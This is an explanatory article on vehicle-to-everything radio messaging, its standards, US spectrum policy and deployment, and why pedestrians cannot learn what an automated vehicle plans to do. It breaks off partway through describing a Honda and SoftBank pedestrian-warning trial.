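# Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication and why pedestrians do not learn what an automated vehicle intends

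## How vehicles and roads exchange messages by radio

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of short radio messages between a vehicle and anything nearby with a compatible radio, such as another vehicle, a traffic signal, a roadside unit (a fixed radio beside the road) or a device a person carries. In the most common type of message, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and heading several times a second. A second car hidden behind a building can then warn its driver, or brake, before the first car comes into view.

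US regulators set aside radio spectrum for V2X in 1999 with human drivers in mind, before automated vehicles arrived. An automated vehicle is driven by software, with or without a person on board, and its intention is what that software plans to do next, such as stopping before a crossing. The software cannot nod or wave a pedestrian across as a human driver can. V2X might convey the plan instead, but that depends on what the messages contain and whether pedestrians have radios that can receive them, which most do not.

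The Federal Communications Commission's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the order that sets the current US rules, defines the branches of V2X by who or what is at the other end of the link. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) links connect two vehicles, vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) links connect a vehicle to roadside equipment, and vehicle-to-pedestrian (V2P) links connect a vehicle to the devices of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. All three can run directly between radios, without a mobile-phone mast. Vehicle-to-network (V2N) links reach the same parties through a mobile operator's network.

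Cameras and radar need a clear line to whatever they detect, while radio reaches round corners and past other vehicles. This is the main reason to add radio to a car that already has those sensors. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, made this argument in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), a proposal to require V2V radios in all new light vehicles. The agency put radio's working range at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensors of the day. It was chiefly concerned with junctions, where a driver turning left from one road into another may be hit by a car they never saw.

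### One message, step by step

Suppose a car approaches a junction at a steady 50 km/h. It broadcasts awareness messages, which give its position, speed and heading. The US version is the Basic Safety Message, and the European version is the Cooperative Awareness Message, currently specified by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, ETSI (2025). The European message is easier to follow through the whole chain, and the US one takes much the same route.

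A car first collects data about itself. A satellite receiver supplies position and time, and the car's internal data network supplies speed, steering, acceleration and the state of systems such as the brakes. The car has to send its most recent values, since it will already have moved by the time anyone receives them.

Software then packs the values into a string of bits. The format fixes the order, unit and range of every field in advance, so the message needs no labels. Speed, for instance, is a whole number of centimetres per second in a field that runs from 0 to 16,383, which takes 14 bits, so 50 km/h becomes 1,389. Heading is in tenths of a degree and takes 12 bits.

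The sending unit then adds a digital signature to the message. Without one, anybody with a cheap transmitter could send a false report of a car braking hard on a motorway. The unit uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute the signature from the exact bits of the message. It also attaches a certificate, or a short reference to one it sent a moment ago, in which a trusted authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine V2X device. For this step, NHTSA pointed to the IEEE 1609.2 standard and to a national Security Credential Management System that would issue the certificates.

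The messages are signed but not encrypted, because strangers are meant to be able to read them. This creates a privacy problem, since a series of signed positions from one car is a record of somebody's journey. Vehicles therefore sign under pseudonyms, which are certificates that do not name the owner, and switch from one to another as they drive. Bauder (2023) examined these switches, among other things, in *Cooperative Awareness Messages*, a study of the messages that Volkswagen's cars send in Europe.

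The radio then broadcasts to every receiver in range, and none reply. ETSI forbids receivers to forward awareness messages, which expire within one second under the usual European transport protocol.

A receiving car checks the certificate against the authorities it trusts, then uses the public key to check the signature on the message. If a single bit has changed, the check fails and the software can discard the message. Passing both checks shows only that a genuine device sent the message and that nobody altered it. If that device's satellite receiver is wrong by five metres, the message will give the wrong position and its signature will still be valid.

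After the check, the software stores the values in a database called the Local Dynamic Map, which tracks the car's neighbours, or passes them directly to an application. The application compares the sender's position and motion with those of its own car, estimates the risk of a collision and, if necessary, warns the driver. An automated vehicle may have no driver to warn, but its planning software can use the estimate along with data from the cameras and radar.

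Vehicles send messages often enough for them to be useful, but the information is always slightly out of date. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. At ten messages a second, the usual US rate, it moves 13.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 metres between messages, about a third of its length. The European rule, set by ETSI, allows fewer messages, with intervals from 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Within those limits, a car sends a new message when its position has changed by more than 4 metres since the last one, its heading by more than 4 degrees, or its speed by more than 0.5 metres a second. If the software checks these conditions every tenth of a second, a car travelling straight at a constant 50 km/h passes the 4-metre threshold at the third check, so it sends a message about every 0.3 seconds and moves 4.2 metres between messages. A car stopped at a red light sends one message a second. Congestion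 on the radio channel can reduce the rate for all vehicles.

### What an awareness message contains

The Basic Safety Message is one entry in *J2735*, a dictionary of messages that the engineering body SAE International maintains (latest edition 2024). McGurrin's (2012) *Vehicle Information Exchange Needs for Mobility Applications*, a paper for the US Department of Transportation, gives the clearest plain account of it, based on the 2009 edition. In that edition, the message has two parts. Part 1 holds the core fields and is always sent. Part 2 is a long list of optional items that a vehicle adds when something triggers them, for example when the antilock brakes cut in. McGurrin thought "wish list" a fair description of Part 2, because manufacturers need not supply any particular item and some would be very hard to supply, such as the rate of precipitation in tenths of a gram per square metre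 per second.

The European message also has a fast part and a slow part. Every message includes the fast part. ROS, an open-source software framework for robots, publishes code for this part with separate fields for heading, speed and drive direction (forwards or backwards). The slow part holds information that changes less often.

| | Basic Safety Message (US) | Cooperative Awareness Message (Europe) |
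|---|---|---|
| Position | Latitude, longitude, elevation, accuracy | Latitude, longitude, altitude, accuracy |
| Motion | Speed, heading, acceleration along three axes, yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) | Speed, heading, drive direction, forward acceleration, yaw rate, curvature of the path |
| Controls | Steering-wheel angle, transmission state, brake status | Optional: steering-wheel angle, use of pedals and cruise control |
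| Vehicle | Length and width | Length and width, type of road user |
| Slower or optional items | Recent path, exterior lights, antilock-brake and traction-control events, wipers, air temperature and pressure, road friction | Recent path, exterior lights, role in traffic (bus, ambulance and so on) |
| Rate | About 10 a second | 1 to 10 a second |

Nearly everything in this table describes the present. According to McGurrin's summary, the US message contains "only current snapshots", apart from a few seconds of past path. Five years later NHTSA listed path predictions among the contents, but the prediction is only a projection from the car's present motion. It consists of the radius of the curve the car is following and a figure for confidence. A car would broadcast the same prediction whether its software planned to stop in fifty metres or carry on.

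An awareness message contains the state of the sender's exterior lights, including the turn indicators, which is the closest it comes to conveying an intention. If the sender is indicating, a receiving car can tell that the sender is about to turn. The message has no equivalent for an upcoming stop, because brake lights come on only once braking has begun.

An automated car's software can decide to stop several seconds before any field in the car's Basic Safety Messages reflects the decision. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 100 metres from a crossing when its software decides to stop there, and it will brake at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 13.9² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 32 metres, so the car holds its speed for the first 68 metres, or about 4.9 seconds. In that time it sends about 49 messages, all with the same speed, heading and acceleration as those of a car that isn't going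 to stop.

### Signals, hazards, shared sensors and shared plans

Roadside units also send messages. At a junction with traffic lights, one message gives the current state of each signal and when it is due to change. A second message supplies a map, which a car needs to identify the signal that governs its lane. According to ETSI, the map message mainly carries the lane geometry of junctions, though it can also describe stretches of road and the outlines of fast curves. With both messages, a car's software can work out whether the car will reach the stop line on green. The messages give the signal controller's plan, but they do not indicate whether a particular car will obey the light.

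Hazard notices report something that has already happened or is already there, such as a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, or a car that has just braked in an emergency. They can travel further than awareness messages because radios can relay them from one to the next across a chosen area. The radios do this using their neighbours' positions, which they get from awareness messages.

Collective perception messages share what a vehicle's or a roadside unit's sensors detect. A car sends a list of the objects around it, with their positions and speeds. This partly makes up for the main weakness of awareness messages, which leave out cars with no radio. One car's camera can put an old van, or a child on a scooter, on another car's map. The child, however, gets no information about the cars from these messages. Pedestrians' own devices can also send a type of message designed for them. Collective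 perception messages, like awareness messages, describe present motion.

Only manoeuvre coordination messages fully convey a vehicle's intention. The sender shares the path it plans to follow over the next several seconds and, in some designs, a path it would take if others made room. A car joining a motorway could broadcast the gap it plans to enter, and a car already in the lane could reply with a changed plan that opens that gap. An automated vehicle can easily share its planned path because its software has to compute one to drive.

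It is disputed whether the United States will have enough radio spectrum for such messages. When the FCC cut the V2X band to 30 megahertz, the Institute of Transportation Engineers warned that collective perception, manoeuvre coordination and the messages from pedestrians' devices "will likely be lost". Two industry groups, the 5G Automotive Association and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for another 40 megahertz. Opponents suspected that the industry wanted the extra spectrum for commercial services and was using safety as a pretext. The FCC refused the request, holding that 30 megahertz is enough for basic safety services. Within the band, it gave first priority to safety of life, then to public safety, then to everything else that helps traffic flow.

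The Commission also observed that deployments were only just beginning, so neither side could cite a crowded band as evidence. Still, US policy ensures room for messages about where a vehicle is now, while the one type that would carry its plan has to fit in whatever space remains.

### Two incompatible radios

The choice of radio technology mostly doesn't affect what the messages contain. NHTSA wanted a single specification for the Basic Safety Message, whatever technology carried it. But the industry developed two technologies, and a receiver for one can't decode signals from the other.

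The older V2X radio technology, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), uses a variant of the Wi-Fi standard for its radio layer. This variant, IEEE 802.11p, lets devices exchange data without first joining a network. Like a home router, a DSRC radio checks whether the channel is free and transmits when it is. The newer technology, cellular V2X (C-V2X), derives from mobile telephony, and its specifications come from 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 4G and 5G standards. In the original 4G version, radios synchronize their clocks and divide time into short slots, and each radio reserves slots that its neighbours appear not to be using.

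C-V2X offers two routes. On the direct route, one device transmits to another in the 5.9 GHz band without a mast. This works over a few hundred metres, even in a tunnel or valley with no phone coverage, but both devices need a dedicated radio. The network route uses a mobile operator's network and frequencies. It can reach any device with a mobile connection at any distance, but the path is longer and depends on coverage. The two routes have long been known to suit different uses. McGurrin thought it infeasible to cover every US road with DSRC, and found that most traffic-flow applications needed data from cars on every stretch of road, but far less often than ten times a second. Cars could send that data in bundles over the mobile network. A warning that the car ahead has braked hard should go by the direct route.

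C-V2X is useful only if different cars can understand each other's messages, but it has a compatibility problem of its own because it keeps changing. Release 14 of the 3GPP standards defined the 4G version and Release 16 a 5G one. The chipmaker Autotalks told the FCC that Releases 14, 15 and 16 do not interoperate and asked it to write specific releases into the rules. T-Mobile answered that this would freeze the technology, and the Institute of Transportation Engineers expected 5G equipment to complement 4G equipment for years. The FCC named no release. It limited things like power, channel width and stray emissions, but left compatibility to the industry, which it expected to keep equipment compatible forwards and backwards.

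### How far deployment has got

The first buyer of a V2X radio gets no benefit from it, as with the early telephone. NHTSA based its 2017 proposal for a mandate on this problem. Each car with a radio makes every other such car a little safer, but no single buyer has much reason to pay for one, so the market alone is unlikely to put radios in enough cars. The agency wanted them in 50, then 75, then 100 percent of new light vehicles over three years, and estimated that two warning functions alone could prevent over a thousand deaths a year once the technology had spread. The mandate never took effect. In a later notice on the same proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), the agency still credited V2V with reaching past obstructions and through bad weather.

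In 2020 the FCC cut the spectrum reserved for vehicles from 75 megahertz to 30. The 1999 allocation had run from 5.850 to 5.925 GHz, and the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It reasoned that DSRC services had failed to materialise in twenty years, that other technologies already provided many of the safety features or could do so, and that Wi-Fi would make good use of the spectrum. It also reserved the remaining 30 megahertz for C-V2X alone. A federal appeals court upheld the reallocation in 2022. While the final rules were pending, the FCC issued waivers that let early adopters start using C-V2X, including a group of twelve state transport departments from Hawaii to Maryland. The final rules followed in November 2024 and took effect on 11 February 2025.

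The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) allows operators to run existing DSRC roadside units until 14 December 2026, when the agency will remove all of them from its licences. The FCC appears to have kept that date, since the law firm Wiley's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*, published on 1 December, lists six items for the Commission's 17 December meeting and none concerns V2X. The FCC was more lenient about DSRC units inside vehicles. Utah's transport department told the agency that it could not switch its own off remotely and would replace them at night. The Commission let owners decide how to take these units out of service, and expected few to remain in use.

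There is little DSRC equipment to switch off. The same 2025 guidance describes two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse" and counts 124 active licensees nationwide. Of these, 82 had missed an earlier deadline to certify that they had left the lower part of the band, many probably because they had no roadside units there. Licences are the closest thing to an official US count of DSRC deployment, but they are a poor measure because one licence can cover all of a city's junctions or none.

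Europe seems to have no official count of V2X vehicles or roadside units. Cars with V2X have been on sale there for some years. The Volkswagens in Bauder's study, for example, use two of ETSI's standard services, one of which is the Cooperative Awareness Message.

China has the largest reported numbers, which come from the press. *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026), a National Business Daily article whose headline asks whether future vehicles will have to carry C-V2X, puts the number of intelligent roadside units at more than 11,000 by early 2026 but doesn't give a source. According to a private market-research firm, Chinese buyers took delivery of 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X in the first half of 2026, up 13.6 percent on a year earlier and equal to 4.03 percent of new cars. V2V needs a radio in both vehicles, so it can help in a much smaller share of meetings. If two new cars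 from that period meet at random, the chance that both have C-V2X is 0.0403², or about one in 600, and older cars on the road lower the chance further.

Chinese carmakers have had the same reason to hold back as American ones. The national C-V2X standards were only recommendations, and an executive at a C-V2X supplier told 范 that some manufacturers would rather spend on a big screen, which sells cars. The government is now moving towards making the technology mandatory. A draft national standard of July 2026 would require direct C-V2X radios in all new commercial buses and lorries, starting 25 months after the standard comes into force. An unnamed industry source said that work had begun on a mandatory standard for vehicles more generally.

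## Why the messages do not reach a person on foot

Even if a rule put a V2X radio in every new vehicle, a person at the kerb would still have to guess what an approaching car will do. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) states that V2X "still leaves humans unaware of the vehicle's intentions", and uses this as the premise of a field experiment at a crossing without arguing for it. The premise holds up, but several separate obstacles lie behind it, and removing one leaves the others in place.

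### From the radio to the kerb

Most pedestrians carry no V2X radio. A phone can receive the messages over the mobile network instead, but only if a company or city collects them from vehicles and forwards them to nearby phones, and the pedestrian has already installed the right app. Anyone without a working device, such as a small child or a person whose phone battery has run out, is an unconnected road user.

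A pedestrian with only a receiver could not use the messages, because nobody can read the code as it arrives. If twenty cars in range each send ten messages a second, two hundred arrive every second. Software has to check them and pick out those from the car whose path crosses the pedestrian's. It also needs the pedestrian's position, and an error of two or three metres is enough to make the software place someone on the pavement when they are in the road.

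In New York's connected-vehicle pilot, participants tried PED-SIG, a phone application meant to help them cross at traffic signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists the main problems in the field tests as inaccurate location, slow responses and inaccurate orientation. Even so, about 83 percent of participants felt safer with the app than without it, and 96 percent felt they had enough time to cross, but these figures don't measure how often the app was right. A fixed traffic signal is also an easier case than a moving car, which covers about 14 metres during a one-second delay at 50 km/h.

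The software then has to turn its result into an alert the pedestrian can see, hear or feel, early enough to act on. The pedestrian must notice the alert, understand it and work out which car it refers to. If a phone buzzes because one car is about to stop while another is approaching in the next lane, the buzz could be more dangerous than no alert.

Awareness messages report only a car's present motion, so even a pedestrian with a perfect receiver would mostly get a more exact version of what they can already see, a car approaching at a certain speed. Manoeuvre coordination messages do carry the car's plan, but even if every vehicle in the street received it, the unconnected pedestrian the car was stopping for would not.

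### A car that plans to stop

An automated car might be travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when its software detects someone waiting at a crossing 60 metres ahead and decides to stop there. Steady braking over that distance requires a gentle deceleration of 13.9² ÷ (2 × 60) ≈ 1.6 metres per second squared, and the car stops after about 8.6 seconds.

A connected car following an automated vehicle can receive its plan within a fraction of a second if both use manoeuvre coordination messages. With awareness messages alone, the following car receives data showing that the vehicle is braking within about three tenths of a second, but not the plan. Either way, its software can start to slow the car before a human driver would have reacted. The driver of an unconnected car behind can also see the brake lights, which face away from the pedestrian.

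Here is what the pedestrian has to go on, next to a car that isn't going to stop.

| Time since braking began | Speed of the stopping car | Its distance from the crossing | Distance of a car that keeps going at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 km/h | 60 m | 60 m |
| 1 s | 44 km/h | 47 m | 46 m |
| 2 s | 38 km/h | 35 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 33 km/h | 26 m | 18 m |
| 4 s | 27 km/h | 17 m | 4 m |

After one second the stopping car is still doing about 44 km/h and is less than a metre behind where the other car would be. Someone looking at it nearly head-on would struggle to tell the two apart. By the third second the calculated difference is clear, but experiments would have to show how early people notice it.

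The delay matters because the pedestrian can't get across before the car arrives. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.2 metres a second, a person needs about 5.8 seconds to cross a road seven metres wide, and the car, if it keeps going, arrives after 4.3. So before setting off, the pedestrian has to be fairly sure that the car will stop. Waiting for it to halt would take 8.6 seconds. A pedestrian who knew the car's plan from the start and trusted it could set off at once and reach the far side almost three seconds before the car stopped. A perfect message could therefore save at most 8.6 seconds in this example, and a false one could leave the pedestrian in the road as the car came through.

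A device that receives the car's awareness messages could judge the car's motion somewhat better than the eye can. After one second it would have the car's speed, 12.3 metres per second, and its deceleration, 1.6 metres per second squared, and could calculate that the car would stop in 47 metres, exactly at the crossing, if it kept braking at the same rate. But a car that was only slowing for a bend, or for a cyclist it then overtook, would send the same numbers for that first second.

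Telling the car behind is useful in itself, because stopping for a pedestrian creates a risk from the rear. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, one of its cars was yielding to a pedestrian in Denver when a human driver rear-ended it. Police cited the driver for following too closely, as Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Such rear-end crashes are common for automated vehicles. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, a presentation by an NHTSA analyst, Wiacek (2026) examined crashes reported to the agency between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the automated driving system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Among light vehicles, he counted 446 rear-end crashes, and the automated vehicle was in front in 97 percent of them.

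However, early notice of braking would have been relevant to only a small share of these collisions. Where there was no safety driver on board, 78 percent of the vehicles hit from behind had already stopped and 9 percent were slowing down. For the stopped vehicles, an ordinary awareness message with a speed of zero would have been enough if the car behind had a radio to receive it.

### Detecting people without informing them

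Much of what companies and cities now offer as V2X for pedestrians alerts a vehicle or its driver to a pedestrian's presence, but the pedestrian learns nothing about the vehicle.

In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced Vulnerable Road User Alert, which warns drivers when another car has detected pedestrians or cyclists on or near a highway ahead. Volvo is offering it on the EX60, EX90 and ES90 in Europe, the United States and Canada, with timing that varies by model. More than a million Volvos use the company's connected safety system, which dates from 2016, and cars of other brands can receive the alerts through Data for Road Safety, a European data-sharing scheme.

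Press reports differed on what kind of technology this is. Jervis (2026), in *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians, roadworks*, described it as V2V. Autocar, in *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists*, reported that the first car's cameras and sensors find the hazard, the car uploads the position to the cloud, and the cloud alerts other cars in the area. The warning therefore travels over the network, not directly between cars by radio. This makes it less suited to the last second or two before a collision than to its purpose of warning a driver about someone walking along the road round the next bend.

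The pedestrian gets no message, so they don't know that a car has reported them or whether the next driver has been warned. Volvo couldn't easily tell them, because the system holds only a position and has no way to contact the person there. Volvo has been careful about how it warns drivers. Its safety chief, Åsa Haglund, told Autocar that people stop trusting warnings that don't make sense to them "every second time". The company's announcement gives no figures for crashes or near misses avoided.

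The City of Bellevue's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Crosswalk Pilot* page describes a warning for drivers that the city, in Washington state, is testing at crossings. When a pedestrian presses the button at a crossing, the system sends a signal over the mobile network, and any approaching driver who has the TravelSafely app open on a phone gets a sound and the words "Pedestrian Ahead". The app runs on an ordinary smartphone, so it works in any car. The city hopes the warning gives drivers a few more seconds to slow down, especially at crossings between junctions, where they may not expect anyone. It is equipping 27 intersections with money from a federal road-safety grant.

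For the test, researchers at the University of Washington planned to take 10 to 20 residents on drives around downtown Bellevue between October 2026 and March 2027, with a researcher and a camera in the car, and to pay each of them $100. The City of Bellevue's *Want to test a crosswalk safety app?* (2026), which recruited the drivers, lists driver awareness, speed and yielding to pedestrians as the measures. The city's project page listed no results in late November 2026. The study may show whether drivers notice the alert and slow down, but it has too few drivers to show whether the alert prevents crashes. Drivers are also likely to drive more carefully than usual with a researcher in the car.

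Bellevue's system sends an alert only when a pedestrian presses the button. Pedestrians who press it still can't tell which approaching drivers have the app, or whether a driver who gets the alert will yield. Nothing in the pilot is designed to tell them.

The same app also has a function for people on foot. *TravelSafely Pedestrian Proximity Application Demonstration*, from Applied Information, the company behind the app, describes a driver backing out of a parking space towards a pedestrian who is looking at a phone. The two phones exchange the standard message for vehicles and its counterpart for pedestrians, and both sound a warning. The pedestrian learns of the car only because both people have the app, and the warning doesn't include what the car intends to do. It can make someone stay put or look up, but it doesn't help a person at a crossing who wants to know when to go.

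Warnings to drivers are still worthwhile. If an automated car has detected a pedestrian and is going to stop, the pedestrian's not knowing this mostly causes delay, as each waits for the other to move. The danger is greater when the car or a human driver has not noticed the pedestrian, who steps out believing it will stop. There is then no plan to stop that could be communicated, and the pedestrian needs the vehicle or driver to become aware of them. A V2X warning can do that even when a building or a parked lorry blocks the view, though it can't end the wait at the kerb.

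### What the missing driver changes

Radio messages left out pedestrians long before there were automated vehicles, but this mattered less because a person at the kerb could look to the driver for information. NHTSA still bases its advice on this. The eight walking tips on its *Pedestrian Safety* page include making eye contact with drivers when possible and waiting for a complete stop before crossing. For children, the agency adds a rule of thumb: "If you can't see the driver, the driver can't see you".

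The rule that children should make eye contact with the driver before crossing doesn't work with a driverless car. A child who follows it will conclude that the car hasn't noticed them, although its sensors may have been tracking them for several seconds. This mistake at least errs on the side of caution, because the child stays on the pavement. The advice to wait until the car has stopped completely still works just as well.

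An occupied automated car may confuse pedestrians more than an empty one. As Izquierdo and colleagues point out, everybody inside is a passenger. Somebody in the front seat who looks straight at a pedestrian, smiles, or waves them across has no control over whether the car stops. A pedestrian who can't tell that the software is driving could take the wave to mean that the car will stop.

Removing the driver takes away an imperfect source of information. Drivers' gestures and flashed headlights have no standard meaning, so people sometimes misread them, and researchers disagree about how much pedestrians rely on eye contact. In the example above, a pedestrian would have little chance of making out a driver's face through a windscreen at 60 metres. A driver is most useful at the end of the approach, when the car is slow or has stopped and the pedestrian wants to know whether it will stay stopped.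 If the pedestrian hesitates, the driver can wave again and clear up a misunderstanding in a second or so. The car's software can wait longer or creep forward, but the pedestrian has to interpret either action.

### Why the death toll is not a measure of the gap

Cars kill a great many pedestrians. NHTSA counts 7,080 killed in the United States in 2024, one every 74 minutes, and more than 71,000 injured. For 2025 the association of state highway safety offices, in GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), projects 6,732 deaths, 505 fewer than it had for the year before. That would be the third annual fall in a row, though still 5 percent above the level before the pandemic. (The two series don't quite match, since GHSA's figures imply 7,237 deaths in 2024.)

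Nearly all of these people died in collisions with vehicles that humans were driving. Cars that need no driver operate only in limited services, such as taxis in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The 7,080 deaths are a reason to protect pedestrians better, including in the ways Volvo and Bellevue are trying out, but they don't show what happens when a pedestrian can't learn an automated vehicle's intention, because in almost every case there was a driver to look at.

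Crash data on automated vehicles come closer to answering the question but don't answer it either. Of the 1,437 light-vehicle crashes of all severities in Wiacek's count, 21 were forward impacts with a pedestrian or an animal, and he doesn't separate the two. The categories describe how the vehicle was moving and what it hit, but not what the pedestrian expected it to do, so someone who stepped out believing the car would stop is counted with someone who never looked. A misunderstanding that leads only to a long wait produces no crash record.

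A death involving a driverless car may have nothing to do with communication. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Nothing the Waymo could have displayed or broadcast to him would have made a difference.

The best-known case is the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, when an Uber test vehicle hit her at 39 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* attributes the crash mainly to the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to supervise the software but had been looking down at a phone. The operator looked up about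 a second before impact.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car was approaching at 45 mph, so it was then more than 100 metres away, and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 34 metres. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it needed to brake harder than its specifications allowed. Uber had designed it to leave emergency stops to the operator. The investigators also faulted Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators, Arizona's oversight of testing, and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

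The vehicle detected her only in the narrow sense that its sensors registered an object and tracked it. It had no plan to stop, so there was none to communicate to her. A clear signal that the car would not slow down might in principle have made her hold back, but the investigators did not list the lack of one among the causes.

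## The case for sending the messages to phones and roadside displays

When an automated car is about to stop for a pedestrian, its software already has the information the pedestrian wants. Some engineers and companies think the network should be extended to people on foot. Bied, Arockiasamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *ROBOPOL* that because pedestrians will still cross streets even if every vehicle drives itself, the information vehicles share should also reach people in a form they can understand. 5GAA (2023), the industry association that asked the FCC for more V2X spectrum, puts much of its effort into phones because most road users already carry one. It wants phones to complement the sensors on cars, and expects some mixture of apps, short-range radio, mobile networks and sensors to reach the market.

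V2X can carry information in both directions between a car and a pedestrian, but standards bodies have so far worked mostly on sending the car information about the pedestrian.

### The message a pedestrian's device sends

In Europe, a pedestrian's device would send a Vulnerable Road User (VRU) Awareness Message, or VAM. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness; Part 3* (2023) is the standard for it, and it sorts road users into four profiles: pedestrians; cyclists, wheelchair users, e-scooter riders and people on horseback; motorcyclists; and animals, few of which will ever have their own device. Motorcyclists don't send the VAM because they already send the same awareness message as cars. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Testing; Conformance test specifications for Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) is the official test suite for the 2023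 standard, and it covers requirements from the version number in the header to how a device behaves in a group.

Suppose a woman with such a device in her bag is riding a bus. The device neither sends nor receives VAMs, since a bus passenger isn't a vulnerable road user. When she gets off to walk to a crossing, the software switches to the pedestrian role and immediately sends a first message.

Every message contains the time and the pedestrian's position, speed and heading, along with an ellipse that should contain her true position 95 percent of the time. About every two seconds, the software adds facts that change slowly, such as the type of road user and a rough size class. One boundary between size classes is a height of 1.5 metres, because a parked car can hide anyone shorter. The device may also report what she is doing with it, such as typing, calling or playing a game, but only if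 she has agreed. By default, it reports her activity as "unavailable".

An optional part of the pedestrian's awareness message predicts her path, with up to 15 future points over as much as ten seconds. This gives the message more room to describe planned movement than the car's awareness message has. Predicting the path well is hard because people on foot can turn round in less than a second. ETSI cautions that predictions based only on recent path and current position would often be wrong.

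The software checks at least ten times a second whether anything has changed enough to send a new message. The main thresholds, for position, speed and heading, are the same as for cars, but the longest gap between messages is normally five seconds instead of one. A person walking straight ahead at 1.2 metres a second triggers a message about every 3.3 seconds, after moving the threshold distance of 4 metres. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels 46 metres.

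Two more triggers deal with nearby danger. The first sends a new message when the estimated probability that her path will meet a vehicle's changes by more than 10 percentage points. The second sends one when a vehicle or another person comes within a minimum distance of her in length, width and height at once. The recommended minimum along the ground is 6 metres here, roughly how far she could walk in five seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers that in 0.4 seconds, so with a fast car the distance trigger comes too late to help, and any early message has to come from the probability trigger.

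Fifty people waiting at the same light would fill the radio channel with nearly identical messages, so neighbouring devices can form a cluster in which one device, the leader, sends for all of them. A device may start a cluster if it receives messages from at least three to five others within three to five metres and has found no existing cluster to join. The leader's messages give the group's outline and number of members.

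Another device can join a group of fewer than 20 members if it is close enough and its speed is within 5 percent of the group's. It announces for three seconds that it is joining, then stops sending messages. It starts again if the leader's messages don't reflect the new member within half a second, or if the leader sends nothing for two seconds. Five percent of walking pace is 0.06 metres a second, so someone who slows down to read a text would have to leave the group. Clustering is optional, though ETSI recommends it for pedestrians.

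Devices also don't send messages from inside buildings or from zones reserved for pedestrians. A device can skip messages when another device within 4 metres has just reported almost the same speed and heading, or when a vehicle or roadside unit has already reported the person.

SAE International's Personal Safety Message is the US counterpart of the European message. Martín-Pérez, Amador and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Cooperative VRUs*, describe both as versions of one idea, a beacon that a pedestrian's device broadcasts.

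### What could come back to the pedestrian

A device that receives awareness messages from cars can compare their motion with its own, as another car would. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vulnerable Road Users (VRU) awareness; Part 1* (2022), a catalogue of use cases, includes one in which a pedestrian crosses in front of an e-scooter and the two cooperate directly, with no car involved. The standards leave the warning itself to application developers.

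Awareness messages can support a warning that a car is coming, but not an assurance that it will stop. Another 5GAA document describes the interactive crossing request, an exchange that would convey the car's plan. The pedestrian's device broadcasts a request to cross. Each approaching vehicle that starts to slow down for the pedestrian sends an acknowledgement, which the device relays to its owner. After the pedestrian has crossed, the device can send a final message to tell the vehicles that the pedestrian is clear.

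In the earlier example of a car 60 metres away, a reply sent as the car began braking would spare the pedestrian most of the 8.6-second wait for it to stop. The approach is weakest when a car doesn't reply, which may be because it can't stop or because it has no radio. If it has no radio, the phone gets no sign that the car exists.

Phones are also awkward at a kerb, because a person has to take one out and look down. A watch sits against the skin, so its wearer is more likely to feel it vibrate. Augmented-reality glasses, which lay computer images over the wearer's view, could mark the car that is going to stop, so the wearer would know which car an alert referred to. SafeARCross, a 2024 design that Bied and colleagues cite, offers collision warnings and virtual traffic lights in augmented reality.

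Specialists expect augmented reality glasses to take a while to reach pedestrians. Tabone, de Winter and colleagues (2021) interviewed sixteen human-factors researchers, who study how people use technology, for *Vulnerable road users and the coming wave of automated vehicles*. The researchers saw promise in the technology but thought technical difficulties would confine it to experiments for now.

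### What the trials measured

The most detailed figures come from Honda and the Japanese mobile operator SoftBank. In *Research on V2X Communication System to Reduce Pedestrian Accidents*, a paper for the 27th ESV conference on vehicle safety, Horiuchi, Inoue and colleagues start from Japanese police statistics for 2020, which show that 582 of the 970 pedestrians killed had broken a traffic rule, for example by ignoring a signal. They took this as a reason to warn pedestrians as well as drivers.

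They ran two separate tests. In the first, a real car's camera detected a pedestrian crossing ahead. When the estimated time to a collision fell to two seconds, the car sent a warning by both V2X routes at once, directly by radio and through a 5G network. The pedestrian's equipment was a portable terminal and a separate radio unit rather than an ordinary phone.

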